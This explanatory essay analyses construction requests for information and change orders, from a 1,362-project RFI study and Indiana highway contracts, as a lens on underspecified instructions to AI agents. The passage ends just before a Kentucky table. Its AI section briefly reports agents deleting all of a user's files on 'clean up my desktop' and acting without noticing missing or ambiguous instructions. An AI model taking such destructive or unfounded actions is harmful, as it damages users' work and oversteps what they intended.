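# What construction change-order data reveals about the limits of specifying tasks for AI

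## How building work is specified and what happens when the documents fall short

A construction firm signs a contract with an owner to build what an architect or engineer has set out in drawings and written specifications. Where those documents fall short, the parties leave written records, mostly requests for information (RFIs), which are the builder's formal written questions about the documents, and change orders, which are signed amendments that alter the work, the price or the time allowed. Researchers have counted RFIs on 1,362 construction projects and change orders on eleven years of Indiana highway contracts.

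People now give long tasks to AI agents, language models that work through many steps using files, programs and websites, and they often describe the task in a few sentences. Architects and engineers write instructions for a living and can be taken to court over bad ones. If even they leave gaps (points at which a specification is silent, unclear, contradictory or wrong about something the work requires), what should anyone expect of instructions to an AI agent? Many change orders don't result from bad instructions, so change orders alone don't show that the agent's instructions must be far worse. Telling which ones do requires some knowledge of how a building job runs.

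### Design, bidding and construction

In the traditional American sequence, design-bid-build, the owner first hires an architect, who prepares the drawings and written specifications, usually with consulting engineers. Contractors then price the job from those documents, and construction begins after the owner awards the contract. Under California State University's *Forms for Design Bid-Build Major*, for instance, the contract goes to the lowest responsive and responsible bidder that has prequalified.

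The drawings show the design, location and dimensions of the work, and the written specifications set out the materials, equipment and standard of workmanship. The drawings, specifications and conditions of the contract make up the contract documents. Specifying even a door takes several entries. The American Institute of Architects' *AIA Document A201* (2007), a commentary on the general conditions most commonly used on American building projects, describes a plan that shows the door, a schedule that names its type and hardware, and separate specification sections for the quality of the door and the quality of the hardware.

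According to The Construction Specifier's *Specifications for design-build projects*, designers on such jobs typically write very prescriptive documents, and the contractor has to comply with them completely. The contractor must also provide whatever a reader could reasonably infer from the documents. If they show drywall on a partition, for example, the contractor must attach it to the frame by some sensible method, even if they don't mention screws. The documents specify the result but deliberately leave most of the procedure open, and the contractor normally chooses the methods and sequence of the work.

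The owner has separate contracts with the architect and the contractor, who have no contract with each other. Anything the owner and contractor discussed in negotiation but left out of the signed documents is not part of their contract. A contractor that won the job on the lowest price therefore has little reason to supply for free anything the documents leave out.

### A pipe that the drawings do not show

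Suppose an excavator scrapes a water pipe where the drawings show clear ground. The 2017 edition of the general conditions, which Hanahan (2026) reproduces in *AIA* for a course on professional practice, sets out what happens next.

Earlier, the owner had to supply a survey with utility locations. The contractor could rely on its accuracy but still had to take proper safety precautions. By signing the contract, the contractor confirmed that it had visited the site. Before starting each portion of the work, it had to compare the documents with one another and take field measurements. These checks would not reveal a buried pipe that the survey had missed.

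The contractor must notify the owner and the architect before disturbing the pipe and within 14 days of first seeing it (the 2007 edition allowed 21). The architect investigates, and the contractor sends a request for information (RFI) asking whether to move the pipe or shift the foundation. The architect must answer in writing, within an agreed time or with reasonable promptness, and can issue supplementary drawings. In this example, the architect's answer is to reroute the pipe.

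Rerouting the pipe takes a plumber and four days, so it needs a change order signed by the owner, architect and contractor. All three must agree on the change itself and on the adjustments to the price and schedule. The architect could order the work alone, as a minor change, only if it added no cost or time. Often the parties agree that the pipe must move but disagree about the price. The owner and architect can then sign a construction change directive, which requires the contractor to proceed before the price is settled. If the parties cannot agree on a lump sum, a unit price or a cost-plus-fee formula, the architect calculates the price adjustment from reasonable expenditures.

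A contractor that rejects the figure can file a claim, a formal demand for money, time or other relief. An owner who believes the contractor owes a refund can also file one. The claimant must give notice within 21 days of the event or of first recognising the problem, whichever is later. A contractor that wants more money must also give notice before doing the disputed work, except in an emergency. Work and payments continue in the meantime. The claim goes first to an initial decision maker, who is typically the architect, according to AIA Contract Documents, which publishes the form. The person responsible for the drawings therefore usually makes the first ruling on whether they were deficient, though the conditions forbid partiality. Either side can then demand mediation, and after that arbitration or a lawsuit. By this time the pipe has probably been reburied and the dispute is about who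 should have known of it, which courts have their own rules for deciding.

Few gaps in the documents need to go as far as a claim. A contractor may infer what was intended and write nothing down, an architect may answer a question at no added cost, or a change order may resolve the problem before anyone files a claim. Counts of RFIs, change orders and claims therefore measure different things, and none of them directly measures the number of gaps.

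### Five sources of change

An *omission* is something the work needs that the documents leave out. For example, the drawings may show an air-conditioning unit on the roof but no power supply for it. The contractor can infer that the unit needs electricity, but not the capacity of the circuit or the route of the cable, and it may not have priced either.

*Ambiguity or contradiction* is a fault in what the documents do contain. "Match the existing finish" is ambiguous in a corridor with two finishes. In the American Institute of Architects' example of contradiction, the specifications require hinges on a door but the plans show none. Some contracts rank the documents so that one always prevails. The institute advises against this because an owner whose plans outranked the specifications might get a door without hinges. Under its own rule, a requirement in one document binds as if it appeared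 in all of them, so the contractor must supply the hinges. The rule doesn't settle what to build when the drawings show a steel door and the specifications call for timber.

A *differing site condition* is one where the ground or the existing structure differs from what the documents showed or from what a builder could normally expect. An example of the first kind is bedrock where nobody expected any. An example of the second is rock that everyone expected but that fractures far more readily than such rock usually does. Such a condition can lower the price as well as raise it.

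The documents can also contain a *wrong quantity estimate*. Road and earthwork contracts often pay by the unit, such as a cubic metre of soil, and include an estimate of how many units the job will need. If the estimate is 1,000 cubic metres and the crew digs out 1,300, the payment changes although the design has not. If the difference is large enough to make the unit price unfair, the price changes too. *Management of Change Orders in Infrastructure Transportation Projects*, an analysis of 50 major change orders at a transportation department, lists quantity omissions or errors among the top causes, along with differing site conditions and design changes.

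Finally, owners *change their minds*. The general conditions let an owner order additions, deletions and revisions after signing, as long as they stay within the contract's general scope. For example, a school can order a larger kitchen halfway through the job if it pays for the change.

Only omissions, ambiguities and contradictions are plainly failures of specification. In these cases the designer knew what the owner wanted, or could have found out, but the documents did not convey it. A differing site condition is also a gap, since the documents are wrong about the ground, but the designer may have drilled all the boreholes the survey budget allowed. Wrong quantities are often even less the designer's fault, since owners use unit prices largely because nobody can know the quantities in advance. An owner's change of mind may involve no gap at all, because the documents may have described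 exactly what the owner wanted when the contract was signed.

These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. An owner who finds the half-built kitchen too small may have changed her mind, or may never have told the architect how many meals it had to serve, and the change order could look the same either way. The pipe is a differing site condition if the survey missed it, but an omission if the survey showed it and the architect left it off the foundation drawing. Whoever fills in the reason on the form has to judge what somebody else could have known, and money sometimes depends on the answer.

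Some change orders are planned. An owner who has not yet chosen a carpet can put an allowance, or provisional sum, in the contract, and a change order later replaces it with the actual cost. Everyone knew that this part of the specification was open, so a raw count of change orders overstates how often the instructions failed. The count also leaves out every failure that somebody fixed on site without paperwork.

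### How the formal question arose

For much of the history of building, a master mason or master builder designed the work and also ran the site. A worker who was unsure could ask the person who had the design in his head, and the exchange left no record. This changed as architecture became a separate profession and, largely in the nineteenth century, general contractors began to bid on finished drawings. Designers then had to put what they knew on paper for the site, and builders had to send their questions back to them.

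The American Institute of Architects published its first general conditions in 1911 and had reached the sixteenth edition by 2007. That edition requires a contractor who discovers an error, inconsistency or omission to report it promptly to the architect as a request for information. Under the 2017 text, subcontractors communicate through the contractor and consulting engineers through the architect, so an electrician's question about the engineer's drawing passes through two other firms before it reaches the engineer, and the answer returns through the same two.

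An RFI also protects the contractor that sends it. The contractor does not have to search for design errors, but if it finds one and does not report it, it must pay the costs that a prompt report would have avoided. If it meets its duties to check and report, it is not liable for damage that the error causes. Contractors therefore send some RFIs to get information and others partly to protect themselves, and a count of RFIs does not distinguish between them.

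### What an AI agent does at a gap

An AI agent is in roughly the contractor's position. It has to produce a result that somebody else has decided on, working from a description. That description may be spread across the user's request, standing guidance and the descriptions attached to the agent's tools. Software called a harness assembles this material for the language model and runs the loop in which the model calls a tool, receives the result and chooses its next step.

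*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions, divides what an agent needs to know into goal, context and constraints. It changes a request for an exact line count of a file to a request for "a suitable summary", or names the file without saying what to do with it. It removes the guidance on which data source is authoritative from a sales-report task, and a ban on opening certain material from a scheduling task. It also distinguishes ambiguous information, which a reader can take in several ways, from missing information. This is close to the distinction in construction between ambiguity and omission.

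A contractor who finds the unmarked pipe could cap it and carry on, trace where it runs, or stop and ask. An agent has the same choice between guessing, investigating and asking.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, gives an example of a bad guess in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes agents that guess openly, by stating an assumption and proceeding, from agents that show no sign of having noticed a gap. In construction, a shop drawing, which details how the contractor proposes to carry out part of the work, is a safer way to state an assumption. Where the contract requires one, the architect has to approve it before that part begins, whereas the research agent's user learns of the assumption along with the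 finished answer.

Unnoticed guesses are a harder problem. In five test cases in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instruction depended on a verb such as "finalize" that could mean more than one operation, and no model raised the ambiguity with the user. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the whole task description with "xxxx" but let the models ask what the task was. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still took an ordinary action in 94.6% of its responses in a simulated online shop and 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory. The model could still see the record of earlier steps, so some of those actions may have been reasonable inferences about a task already under way.

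Investigating means looking for the answer in the surroundings, as a contractor does with a tape measure. An agent that lacks a file name can list the contents of the folder. *LHAW* (2026), another test that removes information from the instructions, acknowledges that this possibility complicates its own method. Investigating works only if the agent can reach the answer. Listing a folder may turn up the missing file, but it will rarely show which of two reports the user meant.

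The remaining option is the clarifying question, which asks the user for information or permission that the task needs. Answering takes the user's time, and an agent that asked about everything would be of little use, so *LHAW*'s standard is to ask only when the information is worth more than the interruption. Developers' guidance strikes a similar balance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) directs its Claude models to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", to respect standards the user has not voiced, and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects, and argues that ambiguity has more serious consequences as models grow more capable. These texts are the nearest thing an agent has to the contractor's duty to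 report. They describe behaviour that the companies are training towards, and unlike the building contract they set no deadline for an answer and no penalty for silence.

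## Requests for information on 1,362 projects

When a builder sends a request for information (RFI) through Aconex, an online platform where the firms on a project exchange documents, the platform keeps a dated record of the question and any reply. Hughes, Wells and colleagues (2013) analysed a set of these records for the consulting firm Navigant in *Impact & Control of RFIs on Construction Projects*. *Assessing quality performance outcomes and the relationship with RFI and PCI processes* (Gordon, Rawlinson and colleagues, 2023) repeats the main figures: 1,362 projects between 2001 and 2012, 1,083,807 RFIs, and an average of 796 per project.

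The figure of 796 formal questions, which might alarm an owner who has paid for a full set of drawings, depends heavily on which projects Navigant counted.

### How the selection shaped the averages

The study excluded projects with fewer than 100 RFIs, so its average of 796 applies only to projects that used the formal process often. The excluded projects may have had unusually clear documents, or their builders may have preferred to settle questions by phone.

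The cut-off distorts the rate per dollar even more. Navigant found 9.9 RFIs per $1 million of construction overall, but the rate was 17.2 on jobs of $5 million to $50 million and 1.1 on jobs above $1 billion. Part of this fall is probably real, because a large job repeats many details and one answer can cover all the repeats. But a $5 million job needed 100 RFIs to enter the sample, so its rate could not be below 20 per $1 million. The minimum was 10 for a $10 million job, 2 for a $50 million job and 0.1 for a $1 billion job. The study excluded small jobs with few RFIs, so they could not lower the average.

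The 9.9 is also an average over projects, so a small job counts as much as a huge one. If a $10 million school had 172 RFIs and a $1 billion hospital had 1,100, their rates would be 17.2 and 1.1 per $1 million, which average about 9.2. But the two jobs together would have 1,272 RFIs on $1,010 million of work, or about 1.3 per $1 million. An average over projects can show what a typical small project looks like, subject to the warning about the cut-off, but it is the wrong average for estimating how many RFIs a given amount of construction generates.

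About 79% of the projects were in Australia and New Zealand, Aconex's home market. This affects the total less than the cut-off does, but contracts and habits differ between countries, so the averages aren't a reliable description of American building.

### Replies, silence and cost

The first reply to an RFI came after 6.4 days on average, while the median response time was 9.7 days. Both figures can be right if the first reply often doesn't settle the question. For example, a designer might reply on Tuesday that the question has gone to the structural engineer, then send the actual answer the following week. Builders care about when the actual answer arrives. SMACNA, an American contractors' association, complains in its white paper *Making RFIs More Effective* about incomplete or inaccurate answers as well as late ones.

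Hedmond (2020), in *The Cost of RFIs and Best Practices for Construction Professionals*, a trade summary of the Navigant study, puts the share of RFIs that got no answer at roughly 22%, which would be nearly 240,000 questions. These did not necessarily leave crews idle. The answer may have come in a site meeting or a revised drawing, or the builder may have worked it out and never closed the record. Some of those builders presumably guessed, but the platform's records don't show which ones.

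Navigant also put the cost of handling one RFI at $1,080, which comes to about $860,000 per project for 796 RFIs. The $1,080 is an estimate from an informal survey, so the total is rough. It covers only the work of writing, reviewing and answering the question, and leaves out both the cost of fixing whatever the question uncovered and the savings from mistakes that a timely answer prevented. For example, if asking about a misplaced column costs $1,080 and moving the column after the concrete has set costs fifty times as much, asking before the concrete is poured saves far more than it costs.

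### Reading the questions on Wisconsin's freeways

Navigant's million RFIs were too many to read individually. For *Best Practices from WisDOT Mega and ARRA Projects*, Tadt, Hanna and Whited (2012) read each of 1,684 RFIs from 18 contracts worth a total of $857 million. The contracts covered two freeway projects in south-eastern Wisconsin, the Marquette Interchange in Milwaukee and the reconstruction of Interstate 94 to the south. The state had its own reason codes but had applied them almost only to RFIs that led to a contract change. The researchers wrote fifteen new codes and assigned each RFI the most specific one that fitted, using both the question and the answer. They then did the same for 265 RFIs on Interstate 580, a Nevada freeway.

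| Reason for the RFI | Marquette | I-94 | I-580 (Nevada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error or omission in plans or specifications | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Clarification of the design | 18% | 18% | 11% |
| Coordination of construction work | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| Design change | 9% | 11% | 24% |
| Coordination of design documents | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Site conditions and utility conflicts | 4% | 4% | 2% or less |

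The errors and omissions were mostly mundane. At Marquette, two thirds of them concerned dimensions or steel reinforcement, such as a missing measurement or a mislabelled bar. On I-94, the most common kind was a wrong or missing elevation, the height at which something has to be placed.

Very few RFIs arose from what was in the ground. Pipes and cables were the subject of 30% of the Marquette RFIs, as one would expect in an old city, but only a small fraction of all RFIs arose because a buried line was in the way. Most of the other utility questions must have been about how the documents dealt with utilities. So if RFIs are a sample of gaps, they are weighted towards gaps a designer could have closed at a desk.

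Builders also send many RFIs without necessarily having found a gap or error in the specification. The code for design changes includes requests to simplify the crew's work or correct an error the crew had made. Another code, covering about 4% of the RFIs on each Wisconsin project, was for requests to substitute a material, sometimes because the builder had a surplus of it. In Nevada, the first contractor on part of the job had left by mutual agreement after a dispute over whether the design could be built, and its successor sent many RFIs because it worried that the earlier work contained mistakes.

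Tadt and colleagues also asked whether each RFI should have been sent. They called an RFI unjustified if the contract documents already held the answer, if it questioned the builder's own means and methods, or if it asked for a design change that the project team would not consider. About 12% of all RFIs were unjustified, as were more than a quarter of the Marquette RFIs that asked for clarification of the design. On I-94, the researchers attributed 27% of RFIs to errors or omissions in the plans, yet judged 18% of those unjustified. Presumably the builder had alleged an omission and the missing item was on another sheet. Even a careful reader who knows the answer cannot always tell whether the problem was in the documents or in how someone used them.

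About one RFI in six led to a contract modification, Wisconsin's term for a change order. The researchers could calculate this share only for contracts whose records let them trace RFIs to the modification log, and it varied widely among those contracts. Most RFIs ended in an explanation or a small correction that did not change the price or schedule.

The reported rate was 2.4 RFIs per $1 million, but dividing 1,684 RFIs by $857 million gives 2.0. Most of the difference seems to come from one unfinished contract, the Mitchell Interchange on the I-94 project, which had 218 RFIs when it was 14% complete. On a $162 million contract, that is 1.3 per $1 million. The report lists nearly ten, which is about the rate for the work completed by then. That rate would be a fair forecast for the whole contract only if RFIs kept arriving at the same pace until the end, and the study's timing data show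 that they do not.

Other versions of the Wisconsin figures are in circulation, including 2.5 RFIs per $1 million and 13.2% unjustified. The Navigant study's statement that 55% of the RFIs were answered on time is the one to avoid, because it results from counting two of the 18 contracts as zero when they had no answer dates. Tadt and colleagues themselves give 66%, with an average response time of 7.1 days against the state's target of seven.

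The Wisconsin contracts were not filtered by Navigant's cut-off, so they can be used to test its effect. The nine worth between $5 million and $50 million had 2.6 RFIs per $1 million overall. Only two had the 100 or more RFIs needed to pass the cut-off, and each had 4.0 per $1 million. Dropping the other seven would therefore have raised the rate from 2.6 to 4.0. That is still far below Navigant's 17.2 for jobs of that size, so the cut-off cannot explain the whole difference. RFIs were already routine on buildings, but highway departments had only begun to use them. Nine of the 23 states that answered a 2010 survey used them, and under Wisconsin's manual, contractors were to settle minor questions by telephone or email.

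The researchers deliberately chose successful projects, meaning jobs that were on time, within budget and free of claims. Their figures therefore describe how many questions builders ask when things go well.

### When the questions come

On the completed Wisconsin contracts with at least ten RFIs, 8% of the questions arrived before the state gave notice to proceed, after which construction may begin. By the time the state had paid a quarter of the contract price, 54% had arrived, rising to 74% at half and 87% at three quarters. Builders evidently found many of the problems by reading the drawings while they planned the work and ordered materials, before there was much on site that could conflict with the drawings.

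RFIs came later on large contracts. The $11 million utilities contract had 91% of its RFIs by the quarter mark, while the $315 million contract for the core of the Marquette Interchange had 39%. In *Request for information frequency and their turnaround time in construction projects*, Aibinu, Carter and colleagues (2019) analysed 53,042 records of RFI activity from 168 projects in Australia and New Zealand. They found the same pattern, with questions coming early on simpler projects and late on more complex ones. Timing also varied by building type. According to *Study reveals the large, hidden costs of RFIs*, Global Construction Review's report on the team's findings, education projects tended to have dealt with more than 80% of their RFIs by the halfway point, while commercial projects handled half or more in the second half.

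A question asked late in construction is generally harder to resolve, because more of the building already depends on the answer. The timing of an AI agent's questions to its user matters for a similar reason. But lateness by itself is weak evidence of poor documents, because on a long job nobody may look closely at the ceiling details until the second year.

Aibinu and colleagues also found that large and complex projects had more RFI activity per day and slower replies. The average turnaround was under five days on projects where each organisation had three or more people using the system, and more than fourteen days where each had about two. This compares different projects, so it does not prove that adding a third person would cut the wait by nine days, but it suggests that a slow reply often reflects the size of the designer's office more than the difficulty of the question. Afzal's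 doctoral thesis, *Improving Request for Information (RFI) Processing in Construction Projects* (2024), which reviews 89 publications on RFIs, reports that consultants say the same of their own offices and blame low fees and a shortage of skilled staff.

*Necessary evils* (Aibinu, Carter and colleagues, 2018), an earlier article on the 168 projects, put the average cost of processing RFIs at A$910,000 per project in Australia and A$337,400 in New Zealand. The Australian figure, about US$656,000 at the time, is of the same order as Navigant's $860,000. This gives only modest support to either figure, because both sets of records came from Aconex, largely or wholly from the same two countries, and some projects may be in both samples. Aconex also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells the kind of platform that the researchers went on to recommend for handling RFIs.

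### A claim built on 4,000 requests

The contractor on a laboratory project once based a claim on the roughly 4,000 RFIs it had sent. Contractors who make such claims reason that sound documents would have required fewer questions, so the documents must have been defective, and the owner, who supplied them, should pay for the disruption.

About 350 of the 4,000 requests, or one in eleven, remained after inspection. Some of the rest were paperwork sent on the RFI form that contained no question about the design. Others repeated earlier questions or were for information already in the documents.

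The exercise does not prove that the other 3,650 requests were worthless. A repeated question counts one gap twice, but a builder may have repeated it because nobody answered the first time, and Navigant's records suggest that this is fairly common. A question already answered in the documents may come from a careless reader, or from a careful one who checked the six sheets where the answer should have been but not the seventh, where it was. In the second case, the drawings are complete but hard to use. In a dispute, the person sorting the requests normally works for one of the parties, and borderline cases can go either way.

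The one in eleven here is still far below the 88% judged justified in Wisconsin. The tests were not identical, and the incentives also differed. Wisconsin's projects were chosen because they had no claims. In the laboratory case, the number of RFIs was itself the evidence, and a contractor in that position gains from every additional one.

Contractors can use RFIs for purposes other than getting information. A contractor that is already behind schedule can send a batch with short deadlines. If the designer misses them, the contractor can cite the late answers as another possible cause of the delay and ask for more time. It can also split one question into five, or ask about a detail it already understands, hoping for an answer that lets it build something cheaper. Afzal notes reports of such misuse in the literature, along with evidence that a well-run RFI process can build trust between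 the parties. Courts have also had to decide what to infer from a large number of RFIs.

Bidders may also stay silent about omissions for strategic reasons. *Natural Language Processing (NLP)-Driven Classification of Pre-Bid Request for Information (RFI)* (2023) uses contractors' questions before bidding to find ambiguities in the bid documents, which is sensible because the owner can still correct them for everyone. But a bidder who spots an omission can price the job as drawn, win on a low bid, and raise the matter after signing, when it has no competitor and the owner needs a change order. The gap then appears in the records later than the builder found it, or only as a change.

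### From questions to gaps

Builders differ in how many gaps they notice and how many of those they raise formally. Suppose two sets of drawings each contain 100 gaps. One builder finds 80 and sends an RFI for each. The other finds 40, settles 10 by telephone and sends RFIs for the remaining 30. The totals would make the second set of drawings look much better, even though the second builder missed 60 gaps and will discover some of them only after pouring concrete.

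The industry often treats the total number of RFIs as a measure of the documents' quality. Gordon and colleagues quote a 2021 study by the Construction Industry Institute, an American research body, in which more RFIs are generally "a 'bad sign'". They also cite a threshold that other researchers drew from 96 projects, under which a successful project has at most 8.6 RFIs per $1 million. That threshold would partly sort projects by size, because in Navigant's figures the average job of $5 million to $50 million would fail, at 17.2, while the average job above $1 billion would pass by a wide margin.

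The form of contract also affects the number of RFIs. Under integrated project delivery, the builder joins the owner and designer while the design is still under way. One comparison reviewed by Afzal found two RFIs per $1 million on such projects, with half the turnaround time, against ten under traditional contracts. Another compared a single integrated project that had 40 RFIs with a more conventional one that had 466. Better drawings may explain some of the difference. But a builder in the design meetings can also ask why a duct runs through a beam and get an answer on the spot, without filing an RFI. Builders on integrated projects may therefore need just as much information, even though the log records fewer requests.

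Gordon and colleagues tested the usual reading on projects run by their own employer, the American contractor DPR Construction. Eleven of the projects had used a quality system in which the team agrees in advance with each party what it expects and how to measure it. The other eleven were similar in size, location and type where possible but had worked in the ordinary way. The first group did better, with a median value of contract changes of 5%, against 13% for the second, and cost growth of 5%, against 9%. As the researchers expected, the first group also had fewer RFIs, though not dramatically, with 5.2 per $1 million against 6.4.

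Before anyone moved onto the site, the better-performing group had sent 9.5 times as many RFIs as the other. A manager comparing the two groups at that point would have worried about the wrong one. The study is small, and the contractor was evaluating its own method. The better projects also put in nearly twice the staff hours before site work began, so the early questions may be a by-product of having more people reading the drawings. That explanation still wouldn't support the view that questions are a bad sign, because more readers can raise the count without any change in the drawings.

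Knowing the cause of each RFI would help, but the records are poor. Gordon and colleagues had planned to compare causes but gave up because the field was optional and many teams had left it blank. *Investigating the cause of Requests for Information (RFIs) in Civil Construction Projects*, a student dissertation from the University of Southern Queensland, shows that causes can vary greatly with the kind of work. Inconsistencies, errors or omissions in the documents led to 77% of RFIs on four building projects, compared with an average of 34% on civil projects, the category that includes roads. The Wisconsin shares for errors, omissions and clarifications add up to 39% at Marquette and 45% on I-94, closer to the dissertation's civil figure than to its building figure. Both studies are small and their categories do not match exactly, but they give reason for caution in applying the results of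 a highway study to office blocks.

Language-processing software should make it possible to sort far more RFIs by cause, but work since 2024 has mostly sorted them by other things. Afzal trained models to recognise the project phase and the type of issue. Yilmaz and Ergen (2024) compared methods of grouping RFIs into topics by the words they share. *Enhancing RFI management in construction through machine learning-driven predictive models* (2025) predicts how long an RFI will take to close, so that a team can decide which to chase first. Joy, Zarei and Nik-Bakht (2026), in *Semantic Mapping of Request for Information (RFI) to BIM Elements*, use language models to link each RFI to the part of the digital building model it concerns, and observe that most projects still keep their RFIs as unstructured text with no such link. All of this is useful to someone running a project, but it is harder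 to tell from the text of a question whether the designer left something out or the builder failed to find it. To determine that, the Wisconsin team needed the answers as well as the questions.

RFIs can support a rough minimum count of errors and omissions in project documents if someone has read them. At Marquette, the researchers attributed about 225 of the 1,082 RFIs to errors or omissions in the plans and specifications, and judged about 18 of those unjustified. That leaves about 200 reports of something missing or wrong, perhaps including a few duplicates, in documents that had been through a quality review before bidding. Nobody knows how many more errors and omissions there were. The interchange opened three months early and $10 million under budget.

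## Change orders on eleven years of Indiana highway contracts

Only about one in six RFIs on the Wisconsin freeways led to a change order. Indiana codes every change order on its highway contracts by cause, so its records allow a rough estimate of how much of the change came from problems in the documents.

*INDOT Project Change Orders* (Padhye, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) analysed 4,998 contracts from 2010 to 2020 for Indiana's transport department, which had approved 22,681 change orders on them. The contracts were worth a little over $10 billion (the study gives both $10.13 billion and $10.31 billion). The study excluded unfinished contracts and those with missing records but, unlike Navigant, kept contracts with few or no changes, so its percentages describe the state's ordinary work.

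Of the contracts, 65% had at least one change order, 30% had at least five, 10% had at least twelve, and 4% had more than twenty. The study also reports that 65% of the contracts went over budget. The two shares would not necessarily match, because some change orders lower the price.

The average contract grew by 8.3%, or 5.6% excluding renewals. Indiana extends annual maintenance contracts by change order, so a mowing contract renewed for a second year can show a 100% increase even if the original contract described the work correctly. Both averages weight all contracts equally, regardless of size. All the change orders together came to a net $415 million, or about 4% of the value awarded.

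Under the state's policy, each change order deals with one problem and has one reason code from a list of nearly fifty. For example, a form from the Indiana Department of Transportation (2020) adds $4,166.80 to a contract for the cost of "plan changes", under the code "Errors & Omissions, Construct Related". The code attributes the change to a fault in the documents but doesn't identify what was wrong with the plans. Some small errors never lead to a change order, because the state doesn't require one for using more or less of an item already in the contract until the total effect reaches $20,000.

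### Adding up the causes

| Cause | Change orders | Net cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | 9,544 (42%) | $266 million | $28,000 |
| Errors and omissions | 6,507 (29%) | $139 million | $21,000 |
| Scope changes | 2,371 (10%) | $109 million | $46,000 |
| Final quantity adjustments | 2,268 (10%) | −$193 million | −$85,000 |
| All other causes | 1,991 (9%) | $117 million | $59,000 |

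Final quantity adjustments saved $193 million. The study's detailed table shows this amount with a minus sign, but its summary lists it as a cost overrun. The four amounts in the summary therefore add up to $707 million, although those four causes cost a net $321 million.

Final quantity adjustments settle the payment for work that the state buys by the unit, such as tonnes of asphalt. The saving suggests that the original estimates were too high on balance, although engineers may already have used other codes to add some of the quantities that ran over. The amounts for the other causes are probably net as well, since scope changes, for instance, include both deleted and added items.

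The four main causes cover 91% of the change orders. The rest include contract renewals, incentive payments, changes in the state's standards and repairs to damaged state property, few of which have much to do with the quality of the drawings. Including them brings the total to $438 million, $23 million more than the net figure elsewhere in the study. The difference is too small to affect any of the comparisons here.

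### Surprises and unbuildable designs

Changed conditions were the largest cause, with 9,544 orders. Of these, 5,463 had the sub-code "constructability", the industry's word for how practical a design is to build. A constructability problem might be a beam that no crane can reach, or two pipes that the drawings put in the same place. Only 677 of the orders concerned soil and 469 the environment, though "changed conditions" sounds like problems with the ground.

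The state's list also includes constructability, soil, utilities and permits as sub-codes of "errors and omissions". Whoever fills in the form can therefore record the same kind of problem under that heading, which implies the designer was at fault, or under "changed conditions". Because the state uses the codes partly to establish who was accountable, people have a reason to choose "changed conditions". Padhye and colleagues did not have the data to check how often that happened.

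Judging by cost, many constructability orders seem to belong with the errors. They averaged about $21,500, almost the same as errors and omissions, while soil orders averaged $58,000 and environmental ones $54,000. The researchers' advice also supports this grouping. They recommend reducing constructability changes with clearer plans and a detailed review before bidding, which would not help much if the cause were a change in conditions.

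An earlier Indiana study shows how much the choice of heading can matter. In *Analysis of Change Orders in Geotechnical Engineering Work at INDOT*, Duvvuru Mohan, Prezzi and McCullouch (2011) examined 158 change orders for work in the ground. Constructability then had its own heading, which accounted for 101 of them. Another 46 came under changed field conditions and 11 under errors and omissions. If the 101 had counted as changed field conditions, 93% of the orders would have appeared to result from unexpected conditions.

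This also makes it hard to tell whether Indiana's documents have improved. *An Analysis of Cost Overruns and Time Delays of INDOT Projects* (Bordat, McCullouch and colleagues, 2004) found that design errors and omissions were the most common and most expensive cause of change orders on contracts from 1996 to 2001. In the 2010–2020 data, changed conditions had overtaken them. Designers may have become more careful, but moving constructability to a different heading could have produced the same result.

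### Why some contracts have twenty changes and others none

Suppose that change orders arrived at random and at the same average rate on every contract. The number per contract would then follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events. If the average is *m*, the chance of having no changes is e^(−*m*). For 35% of contracts to have none, *m* must be 1.05. The chance of five or more is then

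1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6 + *m*⁴/24) ≈ 0.0045,

or about 0.4%. That would be 22 of Indiana's contracts, and the actual number was about 1,500.

The actual average was 4.5 change orders per contract. Using 4.5 in the formula instead of 1.05 produces the opposite error, because the formula then predicts that only 1% of contracts have no changes. No single rate can account for both the many contracts without changes and the many with a dozen.

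Letting the rate differ between contracts fits the data much better. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that can have a long tail of high values, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution. In the table below, its two adjustable numbers are set to match the average of 4.5 and the 35% of contracts with no changes. The other three percentages in the negative binomial column are predictions.

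| Change orders on a contract | Indiana | One rate for all | Rates that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| At least 5 | 30% | 0.4% | 31% |
| At least 12 | 10% | almost 0% | 12% |
| More than 20 | 4% | almost 0% | 4% |

Change orders are therefore heavily concentrated, and few contracts had close to the average of 4.5. Contracts with one to four change orders had at most about 7,000 in total, so at least 69% of all change orders fell on 30% of the contracts.

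Contract size explains part of this, since more can go wrong on a large job. In the state's Greenfield district, road contracts averaged nearly 13 change orders, and other contracts averaged 4.5. But the average road contract was worth $6.1 million, compared with $1.4 million for the others. Road contracts had fewer change orders per $1 million, at 2.1 compared with 3.2 for other contracts.

The researchers' statistical model shows the same effect across the state. For a road contract in a rural part of Greenfield, it estimates a 15% chance of ten or more change orders at a contract value of $1 million, and 59% at $5 million. Contracts in towns were also more likely to have changes than similar rural ones, perhaps because crews have less space and more organisations to coordinate with.

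The researchers had no data on the quality of the bid documents, the contractors, or the number of bidders, so the model doesn't include them. Some of the clustering that remains after allowing for size may come from bad drawings, but the Indiana figures can't show how much.

Clustering can also arise when one change causes another. Rerouting a pipe may mean moving a manhole, which may mean redesigning a kerb. If each change makes the next more likely, the result can be the same negative binomial counts that a mixture of easy and difficult contracts would produce, so it is impossible to tell the two apart from the counts alone.

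In Kentucky, utility problems and ground problems tended to occur on the same road projects. Of 610 projects, 60 had changes caused by utilities and 71 had changes caused by ground conditions. If the two were unrelated, about seven projects would have had both, but 23 did. Size may explain some of this, because a longer road crosses more pipes and more kinds of soil.

### What better planning might have prevented in Kentucky

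The Kentucky figures come from *Change Orders and Lessons Learned*, in which Goodrum, Taylor and colleagues sorted the causes of change on projects that the state completed between 2005 and August 2008. They began with 2,276 projects and dropped 1,166 whose net change was within $100 of zero. The 610 projects they analysed had therefore all changed in some way, so the figures below aren't rates for all of Kentucky's road work.

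The totals in this table multiply the number of projects by the average cost for each cause.

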